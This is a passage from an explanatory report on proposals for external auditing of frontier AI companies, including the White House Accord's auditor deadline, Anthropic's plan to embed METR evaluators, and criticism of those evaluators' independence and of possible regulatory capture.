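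American companies have made a looser promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The hiring deadline does not in itself entitle auditors to see anything in particular. A company could meet it by hiring a team to read confidential records and examine activations, or by hiring one to send queries for a week.

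### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement. He called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes evaluators inside laboratories in an outline for legislation, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

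This would go further than the Accord or the Code, mainly in access to people, records and the training process. It would also give evaluators more time, since they would always be there and wouldn't have to fit their work into the week before a release. Their access to a model's internals would depend on what "employee-like" meant in practice, because an AI company's interpretability researchers work with activations every day and its legal staff never see them.

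The bank comparison drew criticism even before METR moved in. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

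Anthropic partly addressed these concerns in its October announcement, which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, although it could have vetoed those of the October review. METR's November findings were not entirely favourable. But Anthropic can still require redactions, the team has only six members, and people's friendships have not changed. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

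The November proposal would meet the objection about authority if Congress made access compulsory, because a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators after a bad report. Legislation would not by itself make evaluators independent. Bank supervisors work for a public authority, whereas METR is a private organisation that depends on the cooperation of the companies it studies. Brundage and colleagues recommend three rules, which would address conflicts over money and careers better than those arising from friendships: auditors should disclose their financial relationships, people should wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, and companies should be unable to shop around for a lenient auditor.

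David Sacks, a presidential adviser, attacked the plan from the opposite direction. He called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a reasonable worry about compulsory tests that only large companies can afford. It is a weaker objection to evaluators inside the laboratories, since the companies that proposed or backed the idea would have to open their own records. The risk of capture would depend largely on who chose the evaluators.
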